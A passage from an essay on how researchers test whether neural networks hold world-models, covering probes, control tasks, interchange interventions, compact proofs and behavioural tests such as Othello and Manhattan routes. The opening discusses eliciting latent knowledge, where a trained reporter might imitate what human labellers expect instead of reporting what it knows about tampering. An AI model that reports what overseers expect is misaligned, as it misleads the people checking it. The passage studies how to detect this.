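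Natural latents would remove only part of this difficulty. If the diamond's presence is a natural latent, the predictor's model contains it and a correct translation exists. But the human simulator would still fit the training labels as well as the translator does, so the designer would need some other reason to expect training to produce the translator.

Researchers can test the reporter if they know more than the people who supply the labels. They could stage thefts in a simulated vault, let labellers see only the camera images, train the reporter on cases where the labellers are right, and then test it on cases of tampering. A reporter that answered "no" when the labellers would say "yes" would be getting information from the predictor that the labellers didn't have. Success across many kinds of tampering would be encouraging, but researchers can stage only tricks that they understand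 themselves. The original worry was about systems that represent events no person would recognise, and researchers would have no correct answers to check those reports against.

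## What a successful readout proves

Suppose a linear probe reads the household robot's position from its network's activations and is nearly always right. This accuracy alone doesn't prove that the network holds a floor plan and uses it to navigate. The probe could have learned the answers itself, the camera images could have been enough to determine them, or the network could represent the position without using it. Researchers have developed checks for all three possibilities, but they disagree about how much it proves when a network passes them.

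### Control tasks

Investigators train a probe on labelled examples, so a flexible enough probe can memorise many of the labels. Its accuracy therefore depends on its own ability to learn as well as on what the model's representations encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure that ability separately with a control task. If the probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, the investigator gives each distinct word a random label, uses that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe on the result. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which a probe can learn is usually a verb without detecting what it does in the sentence. The probe's accuracy on the random labels shows how well it can learn such pairings of words with labels.

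selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe gets 95% of the real labels right and 90% of the random ones, its selectivity (the difference between the two) is only 5 points, and memorising could explain most of its success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats low selectivity as inconclusive, since it doesn't show what the probe relied on. Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is another reason to prefer simple readouts.

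The method assumes that activations can't help with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this after testing a new kind of probe that got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The probe probably did well on random labels because activations that identify a word also help a probe look up its label, even a random one. Likewise, if an investigator gave each square metre of the robot's floor a random label and the probe learned them all, this might only show that the activations identify the squares.

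A control is therefore more useful when it is designed to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. One control shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the activations and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they must have detected more than position. Their average margins over it were 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models tested, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

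### What the input gives away

A control task can reveal a probe that memorises, but a selective probe may still report something obvious from the input. Li and colleagues' condition for a learned world-model excludes such cases. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this yes-or-no condition into a scale. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a declared set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the best score it can reach from everything the network receives. The gap between them is the headroom, and the result is the share of it that the probe recovers:

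U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a probe predicts the robot's distance from the window with an R² of 0.6. If the brightness of the image alone gives 0.5 and the full image gives 0.9, U is 0.25. If brightness gives 0.1 and the full image gives 0.7, the same probe score means a U of 0.83. For a numerical variable, the floor is

1 − (average variance left once the simple inputs are known) / (total variance)

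and the ceiling replaces the simple inputs with the full input.

The headroom can disappear because the simple inputs come to determine the variable, which raises the floor, or because the full input stops revealing it, which lowers the ceiling. Garg shows why this matters with small transformers, of up to 794,000 parameters, that combine the results of several noisy studies. To weight the studies properly, a network has to infer how much the true effects differ between them, which isn't given in the input. When Garg made the individual studies noisier relative to those differences, the data contained less information, but the largest network still extracted about the same share of it. The probe's score for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40 in that network, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so U went from 0.78 to 0.82. Prediction errors also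 rose at least twelvefold, which together with the lower probe score could suggest that the representation had broken down if the floor and ceiling weren't measured.

### The Othello board again

In the original Othello experiments, linear probes did badly when the labels were black, white and empty, but very well when they were mine, yours and empty. Garg reran both kinds of probe on the released network and set a floor for each. The richest floor uses a summary of the moves that records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not which discs were later turned over. It therefore measures how much of the board one can predict without applying the rule for turning discs over, which makes Othello hard to track. The ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board.

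For black, white and empty, this floor is 0.80 and the linear probe scores 0.74:

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

For the relative labels, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe scores 0.99. These rounded figures give a U of about 0.95, while Garg's unrounded ones give 0.92. So the network has computed nearly all of what the flips add, in a form a linear probe can read.

The choice of simple inputs makes a large difference to the absolute labels and almost none to the relative ones:

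| What the floor uses | Floor | U, black or white | U, mine or yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square and the move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Also the latest moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80–0.81 | −0.30 | 0.92 |

An investigator who stopped at the first row would have credited the black-or-white probe with a third of the headroom. Garg recommends declaring the simple inputs before looking at any probe scores, and reporting several floors if no choice is obvious.

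A negative U means that this readout gives no evidence that the network represents the board, but the network may still represent it. The same activations passed the test with the other labels. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered 45% of the headroom. That figure is probably too low, because Garg trained the probe on far fewer positions than the original researchers used. Their best nonlinear probe was right on about 98% of squares, which would be about 90% of the headroom over the same floor.

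### Places, truth and users

Garg also computed floors for well-known probes of language models. For places and dates, the floor uses only the spelling of a name, broken into fragments of two to four characters. The probes are the published ones for two sizes of the model Llama-2, with 7 and 70 billion parameters:

| Variable | Floor (R²) | Probe, smaller and larger model | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
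| Location, world | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| Location, United States | 0.46 | 0.80 and 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | below the floor, and 4% |
| Date, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 and 0.83 | 46% and 58% |
| Date, news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 and 0.75 | 21% and 54% |
| Date, entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 and 0.89 | 75% and 86% |

The spelling of a place's name reveals a surprising amount about its location, but the models clearly add information at the scale of countries. They may not add any within New York City, because many of the names there contain a borough or a number. Even for the world, the improvement over spelling includes whatever the model learned about each place during training. Recovering that information shows that the model has information about where places are, but it could store these locations as separate facts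 without arranging them on a map.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true along one direction in their activations. On statements of the form "x is larger than y", a predictor that uses only the wording is right 99% of the time, so a probe's success there proves little. Training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another is much more informative. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording-based predictor was at chance (0.49), while the published probes reached 0.97. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements got 7% of "smaller than" statements right in a 13-billion-parameter model, and 55% in the 70-billion one. The smaller model's probe had picked up something that reverses when the wording does, which testing on more "larger than" statements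 would not have revealed.

Researchers before Garg had read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a predictor that saw only the words of the conversation scored 92% to 98%. Language models playing users with these attributes generated the conversations, and the text was meant to reveal those attributes. Garg concludes that these results neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

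Outside artificial tasks, the floor and the ceiling are estimates, and underestimating either one inflates U. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling for the language models and set it to 1, which lowers U. A better predictor from the same text might raise the floor and lower U further, so these percentages are approximate. A high U also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads.

### Interventions with an unrestricted map

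Interchange interventions test whether the network uses a variable, but the researcher has to decide what to swap. A network may spread a variable over many units, so researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish its computation. Training adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects the intended model predicts. The usual method, distributed alignment search, allows only rotations of the activation space as maps.

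If the map can be any reversible function, this test proves almost nothing. The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
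- The network already gives the right answers.

Any algorithm for the task then matches the network perfectly under some map. Suppose, for example, that a network adds two whole numbers, x and y, and we compare it with a contrived algorithm. The algorithm records whether x is prime, then outputs x + y if the record is correct and 0 if it isn't. Without intervention the record is always correct, so the algorithm and the network agree on every input. But if we copy the record from a run on (4, 4) into a run on (3, 4), it becomes "not prime", which is wrong for 3, so the algorithm outputs 0.

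The map can make the network do the same. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input from them, write "prime" or "not prime" in one coordinate, and keep the identity of the input in the others. After the swap, the coordinates combine "not prime" with "the input was (3, 4)". No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map can convert it into any unused activations, including some that lead the network to output 0. The general proof builds such a map layer by layer. The test for primes is still in the map rather than in the network.

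This proves that a map exists, not that anyone can find it in practice. But the paper's experiments came uncomfortably close to finding one. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a powerful enough map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights almost perfectly. It also matched small trained models that can't do the task, although less closely. On another task, using a small network with random weights, the most complex map got more than 80% of the swaps right.

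Some matches failed. The score stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies its first input before doing anything else, apparently because the map wasn't powerful enough. The map for the "Juana" task failed when the names in the test sentences differed from those in training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore reveal when a map has learned the answers, much as it did with the truth probes.

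The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and in the experiments they matched the algorithm well only once the model had learned the task. But linear maps could miss important variables that networks store nonlinearly, and researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained language model with a causal variable in nonlinear form. This is somewhat reassuring, although investigators who search mostly with linear maps would be slow to find one.

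Training to a specification largely avoids the problem, because the designer has already chosen which activations to swap and doesn't need to search for a map.

### How linear swaps can mislead

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also create a false impression of cause and effect. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that writes ordinary English. The neuron records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

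Say the neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the model writes "are" only when the verb direction is above zero. "The man next to the counter" produces the values (−1, −0.5), "the woman next to the counter" produces (1, −0.5), and the model writes "is" after both. Now swap the diagonal direction that lies halfway between the two. The sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the man's values gives

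(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

and the model writes "are". It looks as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although the model has no such mechanism. The swap has linked a direction that only records something to one that only steers.

In this case, an ordinary run would reveal the mistake, because the unaltered model writes "is" after "the woman". A false account that agreed with the model's normal behaviour would be harder to catch. For example, the robot's network might store a floor plan without using it, and a badly chosen swap could make the plan seem to control the motors. If the investigator knew both directions, it would help to swap each one separately, since neither swap alone changes the verb in the example above.

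Sutter and colleagues also searched for such features in actual models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Distributed alignment search found them in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. The researchers conclude that the right behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network, even when the map is linear.

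In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which the swap works by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway isn't necessarily a fault, and that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Any intervention that works is enough for someone who only wants to steer the robot, but someone who wants to know what it will do when nobody intervenes needs to know which pathways are active then.

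### Many explanations for one network

A network can also pass the tests for several incompatible models at once, although a person who asks how the network works expects one answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by exhaustive search on tiny networks. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", among other ways.

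They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and then for ways to read each unit in those parts as a logic gate. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms to the activations. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways. So a perfect score established neither which algorithm the network used nor where its variables were. (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise notes that exact agreement under intervention doesn't by itself locate each variable.)

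The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with parts of the network, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. The second search found exactly one match in fewer than 2% of the networks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each perform those layers' computation.

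These are toy networks, and with only two true-or-false inputs there are few cases in which rival explanations could differ. A robot's world-model has to support many predictions in many places, which should rule out more explanations. One experiment supports this: when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four functions. They point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

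A designer with a written model is in a somewhat better position than someone searching for any explanation that fits, because the designer can also write down the most plausible rivals, such as "the network tracks only the nearest obstacle", and choose swaps for which the intended model and its rivals predict different outputs. If the intended model passes and the rivals fail, that is much better evidence than the same score alone. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which is the aim of strict interchange training.

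### What a proof can add

All these tests use a sample of inputs, but a proof can cover every input in a defined set. An explanation of how the network works can make the proof short enough to be practical. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 parameters.

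There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. On average, the networks get 99.92% right. Testing every input proves their accuracy, but each extra number multiplies the work by 64, and four was the longest input for which this was feasible.

The networks turn out to use a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that relies on these facts only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assume the worst about everything else. That takes about four million times fewer operations and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95%. Relying on more of the explanation shortens the proof further but weakens the guarantee:

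| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Similar, with a cruder limit on the leftover noise | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation isn't exact, and the proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out, which looks like noise, does as much harm as possible. Suppose ten leftover effects could each shift a score by 0.1 in either direction. If they were independent, together they would typically shift it by about 0.3, but without a proof of independence, the proof has to allow for a shift of 1.0. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle to using the method, and it gets worse as more components interact.

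This also makes the proof a test of the explanation. A false or vague account of the network would leave more unexplained, so the same amount of work would give a weaker guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two follow-up studies, presents compact proofs as a general way to score explanations for accuracy and simplicity together. Trying every input also proves how accurate the network is, but it reveals nothing about the network's internals.

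Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more networks with inputs of other lengths, but all were small. A language model with eight billion parameters is about a million times larger. The method also requires a formal description of the inputs, which is easy to write for four numbers, all equally likely, but hard for the images a robot's camera will record in people's homes. A proof about the wrong set of images would have the same weakness as a proof about the wrong floor.

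### What each kind of evidence supports

Even strong evidence that a network uses a world-model applies only to that world-model. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Yiling Wu, 2026) describes two systems that have the same map of six places and the same program for finding routes, and that give identical answers to every question about the map. When both receive reports of which places are connected in a new environment, only one can draw a new map. No test on the old map would have distinguished them, so evidence that the robot uses the plan of one flat doesn't show that it could learn the plan of another.

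For the robot in its present flat, the evidence supports these claims, from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe reads the position accurately. Someone with labelled examples can recover the position from the activations.
2. The probe also beats a well-designed control task. Its success doesn't come merely from memorising labels or from the shortcut that the control was built to expose.
3. The probe recovers most of the headroom over a demanding floor. The activations make information about position available that the declared simple features of the image don't.
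4. Swapping activations that the designer chose in advance, or found with a restricted map, changes the motor commands as the floor plan predicts. Those activations can control the robot in the way the plan describes, at least on the inputs tested.
5. The swaps also work in unfamiliar rooms, plausible rival models fail, and the remaining activations don't change the result. The robot probably uses the floor plan in conditions like those tested.
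6. A proof based on the floor plan guarantees high accuracy at a low cost. The guarantee holds across the whole defined set of inputs, and the plan captures most of what matters to the network's performance there.

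## Whether trained networks hold one coherent model or many local rules

Probes, interchange interventions and proofs all compare a network with a single intended model, such as one floor plan for a whole flat. But a trained network may instead contain thousands of local rules ("near the fridge, turn left") that together produce good navigation on familiar routes. If someone blocks the hallway, a robot with a floor plan can work out another way round, while a robot with local rules may have no rule for the new situation.

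Some researchers try to settle this question from a network's behaviour alone, and others examine its internals. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) finds no agreed standard for such evaluations and notes that they can lead to different conclusions.

### Testing what a network allows next

The argument for relying on behaviour is that people ultimately care what a system does in new situations, but the behavioural test has to be demanding. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Counting legal moves would suggest that this program had nearly learned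 the game.

They base better tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. In the most compact description of such a world, any two different states can be told apart by some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. The sequence may be long, which is why looking one move ahead can miss the difference. There are two tests:

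- **Compression:** if two histories lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two histories lead to different states, the network should allow different continuations, and the differences should be the right ones.

Distinction recall is the share of true distinguishing sequences that the network also allows after one history but not the other. Distinction precision is the share of the network's own distinguishing sequences that are correct. The network allows a sequence if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

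### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers that predict directions through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

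The first network found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. The researchers then introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one, and checked whether it still completed a valid route:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
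| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The shortest-path network scored very well on the first two measures, but detours on only 1% of turns cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, adding a false street only when a route couldn't be explained otherwise. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. A few random errors wouldn't produce such a map, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan.

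However, the compression score is harsher than it looks. The test samples 30 continuations, and the network fails if it gives any turn in them a probability below the 1% threshold after the other history. Each continuation has 50 turns, so there are 1,500 chances to fail. If errors were independent, a network that made one every 2,000 turns would fail about half the time. The random-walk network, which scored 50%, scored 100% when the test covered only one turn ahead, and it still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were replaced at random. It probably has a much better map than its compression score suggests. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a related test that uses adversarial sequences and avoids such sensitive thresholds.

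### Two Othello networks

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two networks from the original Othello experiments. The one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. It also played almost perfectly legal games when the researchers replaced some of its moves. Nanda and colleagues read and edited the board inside this same network, so the internal and behavioural evidence agree.

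The other network learned from championship games. The two networks had scored about equally on existing tests, but the championship-trained one scored 0.00 for compression. Replacing 10% of its moves with random legal ones left only 5% of its games valid.

Networks trained on random data also did better in Manhattan. Random data includes many ways to reach each state and many possible next steps, while data from good players and efficient drivers omits most legal options. Some of the low scores are therefore hard to interpret. A network trained on shortest paths should give a wasteful but legal turn a low probability, and this lowers its distinction recall even if its map is perfect. This doesn't explain the poor results on detours, where the network only had to reach its destination by legal turns.

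Larger language models showed a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fully determined where three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it passed the compression test only 21% of the time.

### Planets and forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network uses the intended model when it learns something new. Kepler could predict the planets' orbits from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws also applied to problems that those patterns did not cover. The researchers give a trained network small new datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, and examine how it generalises. They call this an "inductive bias probe", although it doesn't read any activations. The method avoids the coordinate problem that made the first Othello probes misleading, because the researchers only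 need to know which inputs share a state.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor.

A larger test used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's forces. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true state, the search returned Newton's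 law every time.

In the test on our solar system, the input contained enough information to predict the forces. No network could infer a planet's mass from its path, because a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects the path. But the network didn't need the masses, because the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. The scaled forces depend only on the positions of the planet and the sun, and the input gives both. The researchers also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network did no better.

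These results are strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't automatically lead a network to generalise by Newton's laws. Other designs can do better, and Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work that recovered the law of gravitation from a network whose architecture already included Newton's laws of motion.

They also tested newly trained Othello networks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network represents games as boards, it should give the same answer for two move orders that produce the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never seen Othello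 scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game hadn't improved either score.

The second score is less informative than the first. It counts boards that differ by one disc as different states, but a network that represents both perfectly might sensibly generalise from one to the other. A network that represents the board well could therefore get a low second score, but not a low first score, just by assuming that similar boards have similar labels.

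In another experiment, the researchers trained some of these networks to output the whole board. The networks often got discs wrong, but the mistaken board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that the networks recover enough of the board to determine the legal next moves, and group together different boards that have the same ones.

### Poor performance or poor elicitation

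*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (2025), a workshop paper, argues that failing a behavioural test isn't enough to show that a network lacks a robust world-model. It argues that anyone who claims that a network lacks one should either examine its internals or explain why the test draws out everything the network can do. The paper proposes combining behavioural and internal evaluations.

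This objection applies to the planetary study. Training a whole network on a handful of forces is only one way to test whether it represents the sun's direction and distance. Another is to fit a linear probe to the original network. If the probe recovered both quantities, the network would contain the necessary state, and the failure would lie in how the extra training used it.

Vafa and colleagues partly answer this with their finding that networks that scored better on their Othello test also learned related tasks better, such as reporting which colour had more discs on the board. The score therefore measures something useful, even if a better method might draw more out of the same network.

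A scientist asking whether a network contains a model should take the objection seriously, but it matters less to a designer who is about to put a robot in someone's house. The designer can't rely on a floor plan that the robot fails to use when the hallway is blocked, so a failed test of the robot as it will run in the house is enough reason to stop.

### What a general agent must encode

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world can serve as its own model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this can't be the whole story for an agent that handles a wide enough range of goals. Their world-model is an estimate of the transition probabilities, so the result concerns dynamics as well as state. It rests on these assumptions:

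- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules don't change.
- Every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent sees the full state and picks its actions without randomness.
- The agent accepts goals made from steps such as "reach this state next" or "reach this state eventually", including sequences of steps and choices between sequences.
- For every goal with up to n steps in sequence, the agent succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve.

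Here n is the depth of the goals and δ is the failure rate. The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model by offering the agent either-or goals and watching which one it pursues.

To find out how often the household robot believes a move from room A succeeds, we could ask it to try the move 20 times, returning to A in between. Its first action would choose whether it wins by getting at most k successes or more than k. If moves succeed with probability 0.9, a good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 17, since the probability of 18 or more successes is about 68%. When k is 18, it chooses "at most k", which has a probability of about 61%. The switch at 18 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.9. Repeating this for other states and actions gives the rest of the model.

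If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

An agent that often fails can still encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But the model may be inaccurate about rare events. In the last row, the error can be three times the event's probability, so the agent's model could leave the event out altogether. That event may be the one the designer cares about most, such as a fall down the stairs.

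The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent trained only to control what happens immediately may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is perfect at that task. This helps reconcile the theorem with the Manhattan results, because a taxi trip has only one goal, reaching the destination, and the bound gives no guarantee at depth one. The shortest-path network also failed badly after detours, so it lacked the competence the theorem requires.

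In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the full state.

Richens and colleagues show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics of its environment, but their result doesn't show how the agent stores that information. Their procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it would also work on an enormous table that listed the right action for every history and goal. Such a table would not have a world-model under Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple readout from the system's activations. An agent's information about the dynamics could be spread over thousands of local rules, and a probe might find no single place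 where it is stored.

### The rules inside Othello-GPT

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for local rules in the network trained on random Othello games. Earlier experiments had shown that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, but not how it works out the state of the board. It might apply one general rule for turning discs over, or many special rules for particular squares.

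The evidence in their interim report favours many special rules. One rule says roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. When this rule is wrong, as it sometimes is, other parts of the network correct the mistake in later layers. The researchers often saw the network's estimate of a square move back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if it combined the results of many unreliable rules.

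They found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. On the whole board, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about 75% of these patterns, the researchers found a single unit in the fifth to seventh layers that detected the pattern, or a small group of patterns for the same move, almost perfectly. Switching off such units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average and barely affected other moves. Other units responded mainly to how far the game had gone, which helps because corner moves are impossible at the start.

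Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out that the network also has a short general algorithm. Readers of the report raised a deeper difficulty: a general algorithm might look like a bag of rules when a network runs it. An ordinary program for finding legal moves uses a few nested loops, but a computer that carried out all the program's steps at once would perform hundreds of separate local checks instead. One reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, in which case the list would count as an algorithm.

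Another reader pointed out that the network has to use partial results and guesses. It can't compute the current board from the finished board of the previous move, because that board only becomes available in later layers. Following the game move by move could take up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers.

A network can have both local rules and a coherent state. This one seems to use many rules to compute one board, which it then uses to choose its moves, and its behaviour passes the compression and distinction tests. A designer could reasonably accept it if the specification covered only the board, but not if it required a single rule for turning discs over that would apply equally well on a larger board.

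### Networks that learn conflicting rules

A network may also hold more than one model. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on pairs of games, and some pairs had conflicting rules. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line instead of all of them. The same sequence of moves can therefore be legal in both this variant and standard Othello but produce different boards.

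The network mostly used one shared representation. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as probes trained on that other game. The representations differed mainly on squares whose state was likely to differ between the games. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers detected which game was being played and steered later computation to match.

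To test this, the researchers took openings that were legal in both games and adjusted those components. Of the probability on moves legal in only one game, 48% normally went to standard Othello moves. Pushing the components one way raised that share to 68%, and pushing them the other way reduced it to 1%. Adjusting a similar component outside the group had no effect.

The second variant was much less like Othello. Trapped discs disappear, and a player can move next to any disc of their own colour. The researchers estimated that only about 19 in 20 million random games of this variant would stay legal in standard Othello for ten moves. When they gave the network one of these rare games, it settled on standard Othello early. Probes for the standard board were 99% accurate, but probes for the variant's board, which worked well on ordinary games of the variant, dropped to 67%.

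An investigator who tested only ordinary games would have concluded that the network reliably tracked the variant's board. Similarly, a robot trained in homes and warehouses might apply the wrong model in a home that looked like a warehouse. Chawla and colleagues used one small architecture and equal mixtures of two games, so it isn't clear how a network would handle hundreds of overlapping rule systems.

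### Detecting broken rules

Most of the internal evidence concerns the state of the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules by which the board changes. They had the original random-game network generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 885 contained only legal moves. That is fewer than one might expect from its error rate of 0.01%, because sampling sometimes picks an unlikely move and each game has dozens of moves.

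They then replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and examined the activations at that move. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. (The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance.) Another probe classified moves as legal or as one of three violations: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, or making a move that only the opponent could legally make. It was right 78% of the time.

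Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how much the activations change from one move to the next, and flags a move if the changes become unusually small from that point on. Its AUROC was about 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 on the best of eight sparse autoencoders. At the threshold they chose for the raw activations, it also flagged 37% of legal moves.

The detector is too unreliable to serve as an alarm by itself. In Othello, an investigator could more simply check the probability the network assigned to a move before it was played, since the network already gives illegal moves very low probabilities. A label-free detector would be more valuable where the network's predictions are suspect, but these experiments don't test that case.

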